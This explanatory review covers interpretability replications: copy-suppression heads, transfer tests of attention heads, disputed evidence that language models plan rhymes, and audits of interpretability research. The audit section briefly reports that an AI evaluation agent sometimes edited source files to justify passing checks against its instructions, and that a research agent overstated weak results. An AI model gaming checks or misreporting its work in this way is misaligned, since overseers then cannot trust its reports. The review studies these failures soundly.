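To estimate how complete the account was, the team removed everything head 10.7 does except copy suppression. It kept the head's response only to the 5 per cent of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. From that response, it kept only the part that lowers the score of the token the head is attending to. It then compared the model's predictions with those of the intact model:

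effect explained = 1 − *D*(only copy suppression kept) / *D*(head's direct effect removed)

*D* measures how far the predicted probabilities move from the intact model's, averaged over OpenWebText. Keeping only copy suppression made *D* 76.9 per cent smaller than removing the head's entire direct effect did. The reduction was 88.1 per cent for the 1 per cent of predictions on which the head matters most.

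The figure covers the head's direct effect on the output, which accounts for most of its effect on loss, but not its effects through later components. The test also keeps the head's actual attention to the selected tokens. It therefore shows that copy suppression can explain most of what the head does, but not that this explanation predicts how strongly the head will act in a new context. McDougall and colleagues say they cannot precisely explain how strongly it acts. A stricter version of the test, which also limited the information the head used to decide where to attend, explained less.

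The account also helps explain why the name circuit recovered so well from damage. If researchers remove the name movers, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so the negative heads have less to suppress. The two negative heads accounted for 39 per cent of the compensation that McDougall and colleagues measured in later components. The backup heads compensate differently, by attending more to the name when the name movers stop copying it.

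There is less evidence from other models. In GPT-2 medium, the parameter test picked out two heads most clearly, and both were among the three heads that most strongly opposed the right answer on the name task. The team found weaker signs of copy suppression in Pythia models, but did not work out the mechanism in any of these models or why these heads form. Removing head 10.7's direct effect changes GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident, but the effect on confidence could be a by-product of copy suppression rather than the reason the head exists.

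### Moving a head's role to another prompt

Most claims about heads have weaker evidence than this. A typical study shows that removing a head harms a behaviour, that the head's activations contain relevant information, and that restoring them repairs the damage. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) asks whether a head that passes all three tests also carries a computation that works in another prompt.

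He tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using prompts about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times. In a Qwen model, he found five heads whose removal harmed answers to questions about adding and subtracting times. The damage was 1.875 units of log-probability, compared with at most 0.486 on other kinds of prompt. Restoring the most important head's activations while the model processed the question repaired 82 per cent of the damage. A researcher might reasonably have concluded that this head selects addition or subtraction.

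Quirke then copied the head's activation from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt. This raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209, but copying the activation from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.338. The patch was moving general information about the prompt and nothing specific to addition, although the first result alone had seemed to confirm the head's role.

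In a table of representative cases, all eight heads or sets of heads that passed the repair test failed this one. Some had almost no effect in the new prompt, while others had effects that the controls matched. Quirke ran the full test on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, with 25 prompts for each kind of task.

Despite these failures, the models may still have a transferable representation of the operation. Quirke checked whether his method could detect one by inserting a function vector into a Qwen model. When the prompt didn't specify the task, the vector raised the success rate from 27 to 80 per cent. When the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task, the vector had no effect. In small transformers that he trained, a similar intervention overrode the instruction in one of three seeds, and the other two were inconclusive. The method might miss a real representation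 when it conflicts with an explicit instruction. The information might also be spread over several components.

Researchers had already tested induction and copy suppression heads in new contexts, although Quirke tested neither. The 2021 study of induction heads included sequences of random tokens, so the heads had to work on combinations the model had never learned. McDougall's team tested its account of copy suppression across the whole vocabulary and on general web text before publishing it. The first study of the name circuit, by contrast, measured the whole circuit on only one sentence format.

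Both teams also made the limits of their evidence clear. Olsson's team graded its evidence for the modest and ambitious claims separately, and the later results for large models concerned the case where it had rated that evidence lowest. McDougall's team reported a figure that left 23 per cent of its head's direct effect unexplained. Neither practice could prevent confusion over the meaning of "in-context learning". Clearing it up took a direct comparison of the two measures, which Yin and Steinhardt published three years later.

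## Does a language model plan its rhymes?

Induction and copy suppression heads help to choose the next token. In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues made the more surprising claim that Claude 3.5 Haiku, when writing a rhyming couplet, often picks the last word of the second line before it starts that line. Four papers tested this idea on open models in 2026. One concluded that this kind of planning is universal, while another did not find it.

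### How an attribution graph works

The original evidence began with an attribution graph, which depends on a transcoder. Because a transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, it can stand in for the layer's calculation, which a sparse autoencoder can't do. For an input *x*, the simplest version computes

*z* = *f*(*Ex* + *b*)

*ŷ* = *Dz* + *c*

Here *z* lists the features' activations, *f* sets the weak ones to zero, and *ŷ* is the predicted output. Researchers train *E*, *D*, *b* and *c* to balance accuracy against sparsity, as in a sparse autoencoder. To intervene on the original model by changing the activations from *z* to *z*′, they add *D*(*z*′ − *z*) to the output of the real MLP.

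*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper on methods, used a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads from one layer but can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one, which makes the graphs much simpler. Replacing the MLPs with these features gives a "replacement model". For an 18-layer test model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts.

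To study a single prompt, researchers close this gap with two corrections. They add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real MLP's, and they freeze the attention weights at the values the original model computed. The replacement then gives exactly the original output on that prompt, and the direct effect of one feature on another becomes a simple product:

edge from *s* to *t* = activation of *s* × weight from *s* to *t*

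A feature's input is the sum of its incoming edges. Suppose a feature for words that rhyme with "it" has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "rabbit" feature, so that edge contributes 2. If an animal feature contributes another 1.5, the total input is 3.5, and the "rabbit" feature becomes active when that total is above its threshold. Pruning then removes about nine in ten nodes and loses about 20 per cent of the behaviour that the graph explains.

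The exact match on one prompt is automatic, so it does not show that the original model reached its answer the same way. The graph also leaves its error terms unexplained. Because the attention weights are frozen, the graph shows what information a head moved but not why the head attended where it did. This matters for rhymes because a model has to find the end of the previous line before it can match the sound.

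Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath report on the website Neuronpedia that researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations have replicated and extended work with attribution graphs. Those researchers' work supports the method but does not retest the rhyme result on Claude.

### The carrot and the rabbit

Lindsey's team asked a model for a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's most likely second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have improvised this line, writing word by word and looking for a rhyme only at the end, or it could have planned the line by choosing "rabbit" first and writing toward it. The team expected improvisation.

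Tracing the graph back from "rabbit" led to the newline token between the two lines. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" fed into features for "rabbit" and "habit", which were already active on the newline. These features then promoted "rabbit" at the end of the second line.

The team then intervened at one token after another in the prompt, suppressing the "rabbit" and "habit" features and adding a "green" feature from a different poem. The last word of the second line changed only when they intervened at the newline. This test covered one poem, and it shows where those particular features have an effect. It doesn't show that only the newline has information about the rhyme, since the team's graph also has sound features on the last word of the first line.

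The planned word also affected the words before it. In the graph for "like", the "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, and suppressing the "rabbit" features led the model towards wording that suited "habit" instead. This evidence distinguishes planning from improvisation most clearly, because a model that selected its rhyme only at the end of the line could not use that rhyme to select the earlier words.

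For a broader test, the team injected the "rabbit" and "green" features into a random sample of 25 poems. They report that the line ended with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases, but they don't give the counts. If they tried both words on every poem, 70 per cent would be 35 of 50 injections, with a 95 per cent interval of about 56 to 81 per cent. If the two injections into a poem always succeeded or failed together, the interval would be about 50 to 84 per cent. Even 50 per cent would be a large effect, assuming that these lines would rarely have ended in "rabbit" or "green" otherwise.

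What counted as a success is less clear. The team lists four poems as successes, each with a "green" line and a "rabbit" line. One of the "rabbit" lines is "Soft and slow like a timid hare". If the team counted that line, it accepted words with a related meaning, and 70 per cent is not the rate at which the exact word appeared. The poem might instead be listed because its "green" line worked, in which case the hare line was a failure. Accepting related words could be reasonable, since a "rabbit" feature may well respond to hares too, but it would require deciding which near misses to accept, preferably before reading the lines.

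None of the eight injected lines on the list rhymes with its first line. "Green", for example, follows "light", "fall", "delight" and "Claude". The injection was therefore strong enough to override the rhyme. The model can write towards a word that researchers insert at the newline, but this result doesn't show how often it puts a word there itself. The team reports finding planned words in only about half of the poems it examined, either because the transcoder missed some of the features or because the model doesn't always plan.

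The team's disclosures about the Dallas example also apply here, including that the method succeeded on about a quarter of prompts and that the team fixed the labels before the interventions.

### Changing the rhyme from the first line

Anthropic has not released Claude 3.5 Haiku or its transcoder, so other researchers have studied models whose internals they can inspect. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), an early test, concluded that Gemma-2-2B improvises on the same rhyming task.

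Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, ran a much larger comparison. They tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 105 first lines for each of ten families of rhyming words, such as those that rhyme with "night". For 20 pairs of families, the team used 85 of the lines in each family to compute a steering vector:

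vector = 1.5 × (average activation for the new family − average activation for the old family)

They added this vector at one token in each of the remaining 20 first lines, either the last word or the newline, and had the model write 50 second lines for each.

Steering at the last word worked in every model. In nearly all of them, the second line ended in the new rhyme about as often as unsteered lines ended in the correct rhyme. Steering at the newline had a large effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. The team reported results for the layer and position with the largest effect, which inflates small differences but can't explain effects of this size.

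An intervention that changes the rhyme at the end of the second line doesn't by itself show that the model planned ahead, because a model that improvises could respond the same way. It could ignore the rhyme until it is about to finish the second line, when an attention head retrieves the sound of the first line's last word. If researchers have changed that sound from "-ing" to "-ight", the second line will end in "-ight" even though the model planned nothing.

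### Whether the line leads up to the rhyme

Maar's team therefore also looked for "backward planning", in which the planned ending shapes the words before it. They took second lines that a model had written, removed the final word, and asked the model to supply it again without seeing the first line. For "And stood for years, enduring every", an answer that fits the original rhyme, such as "trick", would suggest that the line's own wording makes that rhyme more likely.

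In all 23 models, the new word came from the original rhyme family more often than chance. Steered lines led to the new rhyme about as reliably as normal lines led to theirs. Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is a universal mechanism, present in models with as few as 1 billion parameters.

A vector computed from lines that rhyme with "night" might carry a topic as well as a sound, because rhyming words such as "light" and "bright" are also related in meaning. A line about the sky could then lead to "light" without any plan to rhyme. The team checked the training lines and replaced unbalanced sets, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove links between sound and meaning in English.

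*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets a stricter standard. To count as planning, an internal representation of a future word or concept must cause the model both to produce that word or concept later and to write a context that suits it. For example, a model might already represent "Austin" when it reads "The capital of Texas". This would be backward planning only if the representation also caused the model to write "is", which the model could easily predict without knowing the capital.

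They first tried a task that needs planning only one word ahead. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to write "an" if it is going to say "accountant". Among Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, only the largest got more than 80 per cent of the "an" cases right. Features for the planned word were active before the article, and setting them to zero made "an" less likely. Strengthening these features had a much weaker effect when all the others were frozen, so they acted largely through later features rather than by raising the score of "an" directly.

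Rhyming couplets gave weaker evidence of planning. Hanna and Ameisen collected 985 first lines on 43 topics and traced circuits for up to 100 successful rhymes per model. In the larger models, the usual circuit resembled the improviser described above, starting the second line with little planning. Near the end, features that detect the end of a line of poetry directed attention back to the first line, which brought the rhyming sound forward. Strengthening these features made most models rhyme more than two tokens early. Suppressing them reduced the success rate to below 20 per cent on couplets that had all rhymed before.

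The researchers then suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthened those for another rhyme. The larger models produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60 per cent for the 14-billion-parameter model. This is evidence of forward planning by the researchers' definition. The intervention also changed the words in the middle of the second line.

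To see whether those new words helped, the researchers kept steering towards the new rhyme and had the model finish both the original line, without its last word, and the line written under steering. The model reached the new rhyme about equally often from both, so the new words did not noticeably help. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that Qwen-3 models plan forward but show little backward planning in couplets.

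This result is compatible with Maar's. Maar's team removed the first line and counted any increase above chance, so even a slight tendency to prepare for the rhyme would count. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering while they compared the two lines. Strong steering could produce the rhyme from either line, which would hide a small benefit. They also found a few local plans, for phrases such as "in the night". When they steered the largest model towards such words in ordinary stories, only about 10 per cent of outputs contained the word, made sense and adapted the preceding words to it.

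The paper extends the test to new models, but it isn't fully independent of the team that made the claim. Ameisen also worked on the original study, and Hanna did this research as part of an Anthropic fellowship.

### Information that a model holds but doesn't use

Many earlier claims about planning relied on probes. A successful probe shows that information can be recovered from the model's activations, but not that the model uses it. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of its future tokens, but the model needs no plan to continue the sequence.

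To test the difference directly, the researchers also had models continue a story with a sentence that introduced a new animal, and used a probe to predict the animal from the last token of the prompt. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the probe's F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, was between 0.6 and 0.7 in most layers. The researchers then replaced the activations at that token, at every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tested this way, the output switched to the second prompt's animal less than 10 per cent of the time.

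In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) applied the same distinction to couplets. They studied 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They trained probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the rhyming word the model would write, and validated them on another 200.

In the larger models, probes at the newline predicted the rhyme much more accurately than probes at the first word of the second line, even though the first word is closer to the rhyme. In Gemma-3, the gap in accuracy grew from 0.11 in the smallest model to 0.38 in the largest. In ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than a baseline that used only word frequencies. The rhyme was also about eight tokens away, so the predictability of text alone doesn't explain the result for couplets.

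Ma and Rui then used activation patching. They paired first lines that differed only in the last word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". While the model completed the first version, they inserted an activation from the second and checked which word the new line rhymed with. They used five pairs, with 20 samples for each.

Patching at the last word changed the rhyme in most models, but patching at the newline had a clear effect only in Gemma-3-27B. In that model, patching the best layer at the newline produced the other rhyme 63 per cent of the time, with a 95 per cent interval of 48 to 78. Ma and Rui rightly calculated the interval by resampling whole pairs rather than single samples, but it is still approximate because there were only five pairs, with rates from 40 to 90 per cent.

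When every layer at the newline was patched together, the rate was 67 per cent for Gemma-3-27B and at most 7 per cent for each of the other 13 models. The contrast between probing and patching is clearest in the largest Qwen and Llama models, where probes could find the rhyme at the newline but replacing the activations there left the rhyme almost unchanged. A likely reason is that the newline receives information about the preceding word through attention, but the model uses the word itself when it generates the rhyme.

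In Gemma-3-27B, the position that influences the rhyme shifts from the last word to the newline at around layer 30. Ma and Rui traced this shift with path patching, as in the study of the name circuit, replacing only what selected attention heads carry from the last word to the newline. Patching five heads produced the other rhyme 57 per cent of the time, which was 90 per cent of the effect of replacing the newline's whole activation at the best layer. Patching randomly chosen heads had no effect. Ma and Rui chose the five heads that attended most strongly from the newline to the last word, rather than selecting heads individually for their effect on the rhyme.

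This is good evidence that Gemma-3-27B uses the newline, but it doesn't show that the model has already chosen a particular word. The patch could transfer only the sound that the next line must match, with the word chosen later. The prompts that Ma and Rui list also included the first few words of the second line, so the patched plan could not influence those words.

### An inert newline in small models

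*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) split the original result into three claims: that the intervention works at only one position, that this position is the newline, and that the newline contains a plan for the rhyme. It tested them on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, using six open cross-layer transcoders in seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme.

The first claim held. Of the 444 pairs of a prompt and an injected feature, 247 had a detectable effect, and in all 247 the effect was greatest at the final token of the prompt. But these prompts stopped just before the rhyming word, and an intervention at the final token has the most direct influence on the next word. Random features also had their greatest effect there, although it was much smaller. A single sharp peak at that position therefore doesn't show that a model plans.

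Jacopin did not find the other two parts. Features for the upcoming rhyme were no more common at the newline than in the middle of a line, and steering at the newline did not change the rhyme.

He then had the models write a whole line, starting from the newline, and sampled 8,640 lines. The intervention's effect was strong but brief. With one Gemma transcoder, the injected word "around" became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples. A typical result was "Around the town, she went about", which keeps the original rhyme.

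This experiment also shows how much a scoring rule can matter. Under Jacopin's preregistered rule, a line counted as redirected if it ended in the injected word's rhyme family. The number of such lines rose from 21 of 720 to 38. But a line could pass by opening with "around" and repeating it at the end. When Jacopin counted only lines that did not contain "around", the number fell from 17 to zero. He chose this stricter rule after seeing the data, and reports results under six rules so that readers can compare them. The injected lines that Lindsey's team displayed do not have this problem, since none uses the injected word before the end.

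All of these tests depend on finding the right features, so Jacopin also patched whole activations, which needs no transcoder. He took pairs of poems that differed only in the last word of the third line, replaced the newline's activations at every layer with those from the other poem, and had Gemma 2 2B write the fourth line. The other poem's rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines with the patch and 4 without it, a difference that chance could easily explain.

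The experiment could detect an effect if the patch redirected the rhyme in about 1.4 per cent of lines or more. It used only one model, which rhymes poorly. Without the patch, the model matched its own poem's rhyme in just 357 of the 1,260 lines. Even so, if the newline controlled the rhyme, the patch should have changed far more than 11 lines. The newline's activations did differ between the paired poems, so here too a model contained information that it didn't use for the rhyme.

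An earlier version of the paper concluded that these models improvise. After reviewers objected, Jacopin changed his conclusion to say only that he did not find a plan, since a plan could exist in a form that his tests miss.

### Why the verdicts differ

The experiments agree more than the papers' conclusions do:

| Study | Models | Intervention | At the end of the first line | At the newline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
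| Maar and colleagues | 23, with 1 to 32 billion parameters | Steering towards a rhyme family | Changes the rhyme in all models | Strong only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, up to 14 billion | Steering rhyme features | Changes the rhyme about 40% of the time in larger models | Not tested separately |
| Ma and Rui | 14, with 0.6 to 70 billion | Patching whole activations | Changes the rhyme in most models | Strong only in Gemma-3-27B |
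| Jacopin | 4, with 0.6 to 2.6 billion | Steering features, and patching in one model | No effect on the rhyme in the position sweeps | No effect on the rhyme |

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as "planning". Suppose a model uses the last word of the first line, which sets the rhyme, throughout the second line. Maar's team counts this as forward planning because an earlier position encodes a property of a later word. Ma and Rui call this conditioning on the rhyme word, and test for planning by looking for a new site at the newline. Hanna and Ameisen also require the plan to make the model write a suitable context for the planned word. A model such as Qwen3 can therefore pass the first test and fail the other two without any conflict in the data.

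The choice between steering and patching explains less. When Ma and Rui repeated their experiment with steering vectors on the largest model in each family, they found the same pattern: the newline mattered in Gemma but not in Qwen or Llama. But steering introduces more free choices. The best strength in Jacopin's experiments ranged from 1 to 25, depending on the model, transcoder and rhyme. In one case, injecting a different feature increased the best effect from 3.5 to 33,860 times the baseline, although the injected word still had a probability of only 0.009. Lindsey's team gives no numerical strengths for the rhyme experiments, so nobody can match them exactly.

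Model size explains part of the pattern. Jacopin's models are all small, and Ma and Rui found no effect at the newline in the smaller Gemma-3 models either. But size alone can't explain it, since Llama-3.1-70B doesn't use its newline this way and the much smaller Gemma2 9B does. The way Gemma splits text into tokens can't explain it either, because the newline had no effect in Gemma-3-12B, which splits text the same way as the 27-billion-parameter model.

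Lindsey's team and Jacopin also found features differently. Lindsey's team started with the word "rabbit" and traced its causes back to the newline. Jacopin couldn't do this with his open transcoders, so he searched for features whose outputs point towards rhyming words. Such a search favours features that make a model say a word immediately, which fits his finding that "around" appeared at the start of the line. His patching experiment suggests that the choice of features doesn't fully explain the null result, at least in Gemma 2 2B.

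### Which parts of the claim survive

So far, only Anthropic has produced direct evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. The evidence supports the causal claim for the poems where the team intervened, and the injections worked on a random sample. But the position sweep covered one poem, and the team found words the model had planned without injection in about half of the poems.

Maar's team and Ma and Rui independently found that the newline plays a causal role in Gemma 3 27B. For Gemma 2 9B, the only evidence comes from Maar's team. Both teams found that the last word matters too. When Maar's team blocked later tokens in Gemma 3 27B from attending to only one of the two, the last word or the newline, the model still rhymed well. It failed only when they blocked both. Later tokens in that model can therefore get the rhyme from either position.

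The claim that models plan a specific word has less support outside Haiku. Most of the follow-ups tested rhyme sounds, and a model can carry a sound forward without having chosen a word. Maar's team ran one experiment that tested word choice separately from sound, by steering between "night" and "light", which rhyme. The steering vectors came from first lines that strongly suggested one word or the other. On a single test prompt, steering at the newline changed the probability of the chosen ending by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 points in Gemma3 27B. This effect is weaker than that of steering between rhyme sounds, and the vectors could also have carried the topic of the lines.

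The evidence for backward planning is the most mixed. It was clear in the carrot couplet, detectable in all 23 models by Maar's lenient test, and weak in Qwen-3 by the stricter test. Jacopin proposes looking for the smallest model in which the whole original result replicates, including features for the planned word at the newline. Patching could narrow that search because it works on any open model researchers have the hardware to run.

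## What audits of many studies found

Individual cases, such as the rhyme studies, can't show how common problems are across interpretability research. For wider evidence, several teams in 2026 audited many projects at once or used AI agents to repeat an analysis many times.

### Re-running the code

Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an AI agent that reviews interpretability research by running its code as well as reading the report. The agent has four main jobs:

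1. Compare the plan, the code, the recorded results and the conclusions, and check whether the report justifies its choices and gives error bars.
2. Run the code and look for mistakes.
3. Start a fresh session that has the plan and the code but not the report, repeat the experiments and compare the results.
4. Test whether the findings hold for a new model or new data.

The team applied it to 30 projects, 20 of which an AI research agent had produced. Ten of the agent's projects repeated known results, including the name circuit, induction heads and copy suppression, and ten explored open questions, such as how a model represents sarcasm. The remaining ten projects were code repositories from published human research, including Meng's study of factual associations.

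On average, projects failed 27.3 per cent of the consistency checks and 60 per cent of the checks on execution quality. More than 90 per cent of projects failed at least one check on reproducibility. These figures don't mean that most of the results were wrong. The execution checks count needlessly repeated code as a failure, and the research agent often fixed its errors in the next block of code. The most common consistency failure was a missing measure of uncertainty. The team also ran each evaluation three times and counted a check as failed if any run failed it. If a sound project had a 10 per cent chance of failing a check by mistake on each independent run, it would be marked as failing that check 27 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9³). AI agents produced two-thirds of the projects, so the averages reflect their work more than the published literature.

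In a project on how GPT-2 predicts acronyms, the research agent reported a correlation of 0.66 between the circuit's scores and the model's. The report did not mention that the agent's code had used only the first 20 examples. On the full dataset the correlation was 0.72, so the shortcut had made the circuit look slightly worse. With 20 independent examples, a correlation of 0.66 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.31 to 0.85, so the two values are compatible. But readers of the report could not tell how imprecise the first value was.

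In its project on the name circuit, the research agent wrote that its results "strongly" supported the hypothesis, although the isolated circuit had kept −4.2 per cent of the model's lead for the correct name, so it slightly favoured the wrong one. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent was repeating a published conclusion from its training data. In another project, removing the proposed circuit did only 0.73 times as much damage as removing random components. Among the human repositories, one lacked the code for two experiments described in its paper, and another contained a notebook that would not open.

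The evaluation agent agreed with human experts on more than 80 per cent of judgements, compared with about 45 per cent when it could not run code. It found 67 of the 87 failures that the experts found, plus 51 that they missed. However, the experts were three of the paper's authors, and only one reviewed each project, so we don't know how often two independent experts would have agreed. The agent also needed supervision. In early runs it sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass, although it had been told not to.

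### Causal claims and their assumptions

Researchers can pass every check of this kind and still draw the wrong causal conclusion. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability papers should state their identification assumptions, which are the conditions under which an experimental result implies the causal claim. For example, a researcher who patches a component and infers that the model normally uses it is assuming that the patch did not activate a dormant pathway, and a larger effect does not support that assumption.

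Lin and Liu make the same argument about other scores. If ablating a neuron has no effect, for instance, the information may be spread over many neurons. They summarise this as "Validation is not identification", and want interpretability researchers to follow economists, who state the assumptions behind a causal estimate so that others can challenge them.

An audit of ten papers, chosen to cover the main methods, set out to show that interpretability papers do not customarily state their identification assumptions. All ten made causal claims, two explicitly and eight by implication. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Five treated a validation score as causal support, and three did so in part. The other two distinguished validation scores from causal support, and both were critiques of existing methods, one by Makelov and colleagues.

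One person coded these ten papers, and the entry for the name circuit shows why that is a weakness. The coder recorded no test that could have falsified the claim. But Wang's team had reported that the circuit failed its hardest completeness test, and Lin and Liu say completeness is one of the assumptions the paper should have tested. Lin and Liu also describe the study as patching 10 heads, when the circuit has 26, and fault it for not addressing an objection that Makelov's team published a year later.

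Lin and Liu then had two people independently code 30 papers. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The coders agreed 57 per cent of the time on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions. Their kappa was 0.26, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This implies that chance alone would have produced about 42 per cent agreement. Agreement was better on whether a paper made a causal claim, with a kappa of 0.56. Lin and Liu counted either 19 or 26 papers that used a validation score in place of an assumption, depending on how they resolved the disagreements.

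They consider it a robust result that none of the 30 papers had a dedicated section on assumptions. But the coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, which would rarely reveal whether such a section exists, so the evidence from full papers covers only the first ten. Even if those ten had been a random sample, finding no such section in any of them would be compatible with up to 26 per cent of papers having one.

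Lin and Liu point out that the argument doesn't depend on these counts. The group-multiplication networks are better evidence for it than the audit is, because in that case two different mechanisms fitted the same variance figures and ablation results.

### AI agents that disagree like people

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, used AI agents to make forking paths visible. They took four disputed questions, each with a fixed dataset:

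- whether immigration affects support for the welfare state (political science)
- whether coffee affects health (public health)
- whether social media affects teenagers' mental health (psychology)
- whether the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affects body mass index (biology)

Researchers wrote two opposing beliefs for each of four questions and gave each belief to 20 agents, with an instruction to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent tried 100 statistical models over ten rounds and reported one. On all four questions, the agents' conclusions leaned towards the beliefs they were given.

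Only the immigration question had a direct human comparison, from 42 research teams that analysed the same data. The estimates of teams for and against immigration differed by 2.8 percentage points on average. The agents' estimates differed by 2.0 points, or 72 per cent of the human gap. The agents' disagreement about statistical significance, however, was about nine times as large as the human teams'. When Miao and colleagues shuffled the data to remove any real link with immigration, a gap of 0.8 points remained, which must have come from the agents' choices.

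In the logs, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results in the first round. Their results diverged as the agents reacted to what they had found, and diverged further when they chose which model to report. A separate AI reviewer found no major error in 86 per cent of the reported analyses, and a majority of human experts passed 31 of a sample of 40.

Miao and colleagues propose using the logged analyses to judge how unusual a published result is. Their "m-value" is

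*m* = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses at or below the reported result, share at or above it)

If 20 out of 1,000 acceptable analyses found an effect at least as large as the published one, *m* would be 0.04. Of the results the human teams reported on immigration, 13.5 per cent had an *m* below 0.05, compared with the 5 per cent expected if analyses were picked at random. The reference set of analyses cost about $100.

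They suggest extending the method to evaluations of AI models, but did not test it on interpretability data. It would suit a claim about a single number, such as the share of a model's lead that a circuit keeps on a fixed set of prompts. Mahale used a version of this method, with 15,840 combinations drawn from a list of options fixed in advance. Agents might find options that such a list omits. In an experiment by Bertran and colleagues, described in *ForkSCOPE*, about a third of the 1,120 choices recovered from AI analysts' work were not on a fixed list.

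Many mechanistic stories don't reduce to one number, though, because their main result is a diagram or a label. Agents may also know the published answer to a famous case, as the report on the name circuit suggests. A small *m* shows only that a result is unusual, and the unusual result could come from the better analysis if most agents used zero ablation where another method was more appropriate.

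### Pass marks set before the analysis

Researchers can also limit forking paths by deciding in advance what would count as failure. McCann (2026) did this in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* for a two-layer transformer trained to track nested brackets. McCann set four numerical pass marks for a description of the network, then applied them to the original network and to four others that shared its input and output weights but were trained from different random seeds.

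| What the description must match | Pass mark | Original network | Four other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities | Divergence below 0.0001 | 0.000174 (fail) | Three pass, one fails |
| Weights | Largest mean squared difference below 0.001 | 0 (automatic pass) | 0.26 to 0.30 (all fail) |
| Effects of patching components | Correlation above 0.99 | 0.9996 (automatic pass) | 0.52 to 0.69 (all fail) |
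| Effects of ablating components | Correlation above 0.99 | 0.9997 (automatic pass) | Same measurement as above |

The automatic passes show that a fixed threshold is not enough if the quantities being compared can change. McCann had planned to write the description as a separate program and compile it into a network. The software was unavailable, so McCann used a simplified, annotated version of the trained network as the description, which made the weights match by construction. McCann had also planned to predict each component's effect with a fast approximation, but the correlations between its predictions and the measured effects ranged from −0.63 to 0.59. McCann switched to a method whose predictions must mathematically equal the measured effects, apart from small numerical errors. McCann explains both changes and tells readers not to count these passes as evidence about the mechanism.

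The failures were more useful. The original network missed the first pass mark by a factor of 1.74, mainly because it hedged between neighbouring nesting depths, and McCann reported the miss instead of relaxing the mark. The other networks mostly behaved as described, but predictions about their components failed, so McCann looked for a systematic difference between the networks. When McCann rotated one network's activations into a second network's coordinates, a sparse autoencoder trained on the second reconstructed them almost as well as the activations it was trained on. McCann found a similar pattern in nine Pythia-70m models. Without the other pass marks, the networks' similar outputs could easily have looked like evidence that their internals matched.

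Several other papers from 2026 publish their predictions along with what happened. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), which studies the rules that survive a language model's training, lists every registered prediction as passed, failed or impossible to score. It named seven outcomes in advance that would count as refutations, and two of them occurred. It also reserves three random seeds for a later replication, and nobody has looked at their results.

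*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026), which examines whether models represent intermediate values when they solve arithmetic problems, separates preregistered analyses from exploratory ones and pilots. A preregistered test for such a value at the end of the prompt could not be scored, because a sanity check did no better than always guessing the most common answer. The analysis that did find a signal was exploratory. Preregistering a test doesn't ensure that it works, and a pilot can be a good way to find out whether it does. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), a study of automated label scoring, adds outcomes to its registered plans without editing the decision rules, and it lists one of its main outcomes as "not resolved".

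### The missing survival rate

Researchers who retest old results now have more places to publish. The interpretability workshop BlackboxNLP announced a special track for reproducing established findings in its *Call for Papers* (2026). It justifies the track by citing illusions in BERT and GPT-2, and plausible explanations obtained from random networks. It encourages authors to use random baselines, report effect sizes, and test other datasets and models. The machine learning conference NeurIPS has also made a long-running reproducibility challenge an official track. *MLRC 2026* (2026) says a careful failure to reproduce a result is as valuable as a confirmation. But the track covers only claims published since 2025, which excludes the original studies of induction heads, the name circuit and factual associations.

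In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) point out that many useful checks never become papers. Replications and objections are scattered across forum posts, social media and chat servers, where they are hard to find and may disappear. They propose a shared platform where researchers could attach such results to the original claims and revise them at any time. Their main example is the dispute over group multiplication.

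No audit has measured how often published mechanistic stories hold up when retested. Bai's team included only ten human projects, Lin and Liu coded papers' statements about their assumptions, and Miao's team worked in other fields. To measure that rate, auditors would need to draw stories at random from a complete list, such as every circuit paper at certain conferences. They would then need to test each story on new inputs and judge cause, role, scope and uniqueness separately.

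If about half the stories held up, estimating that rate to within 10 percentage points would require checking about 96 of them (0.25 × (1.96/0.10)²). Bai's human judges often needed more than 3.35 hours to evaluate one human-written repository. At that pace, 96 evaluations would take over 320 hours, not counting time to design new experiments that test a story against competing explanations.

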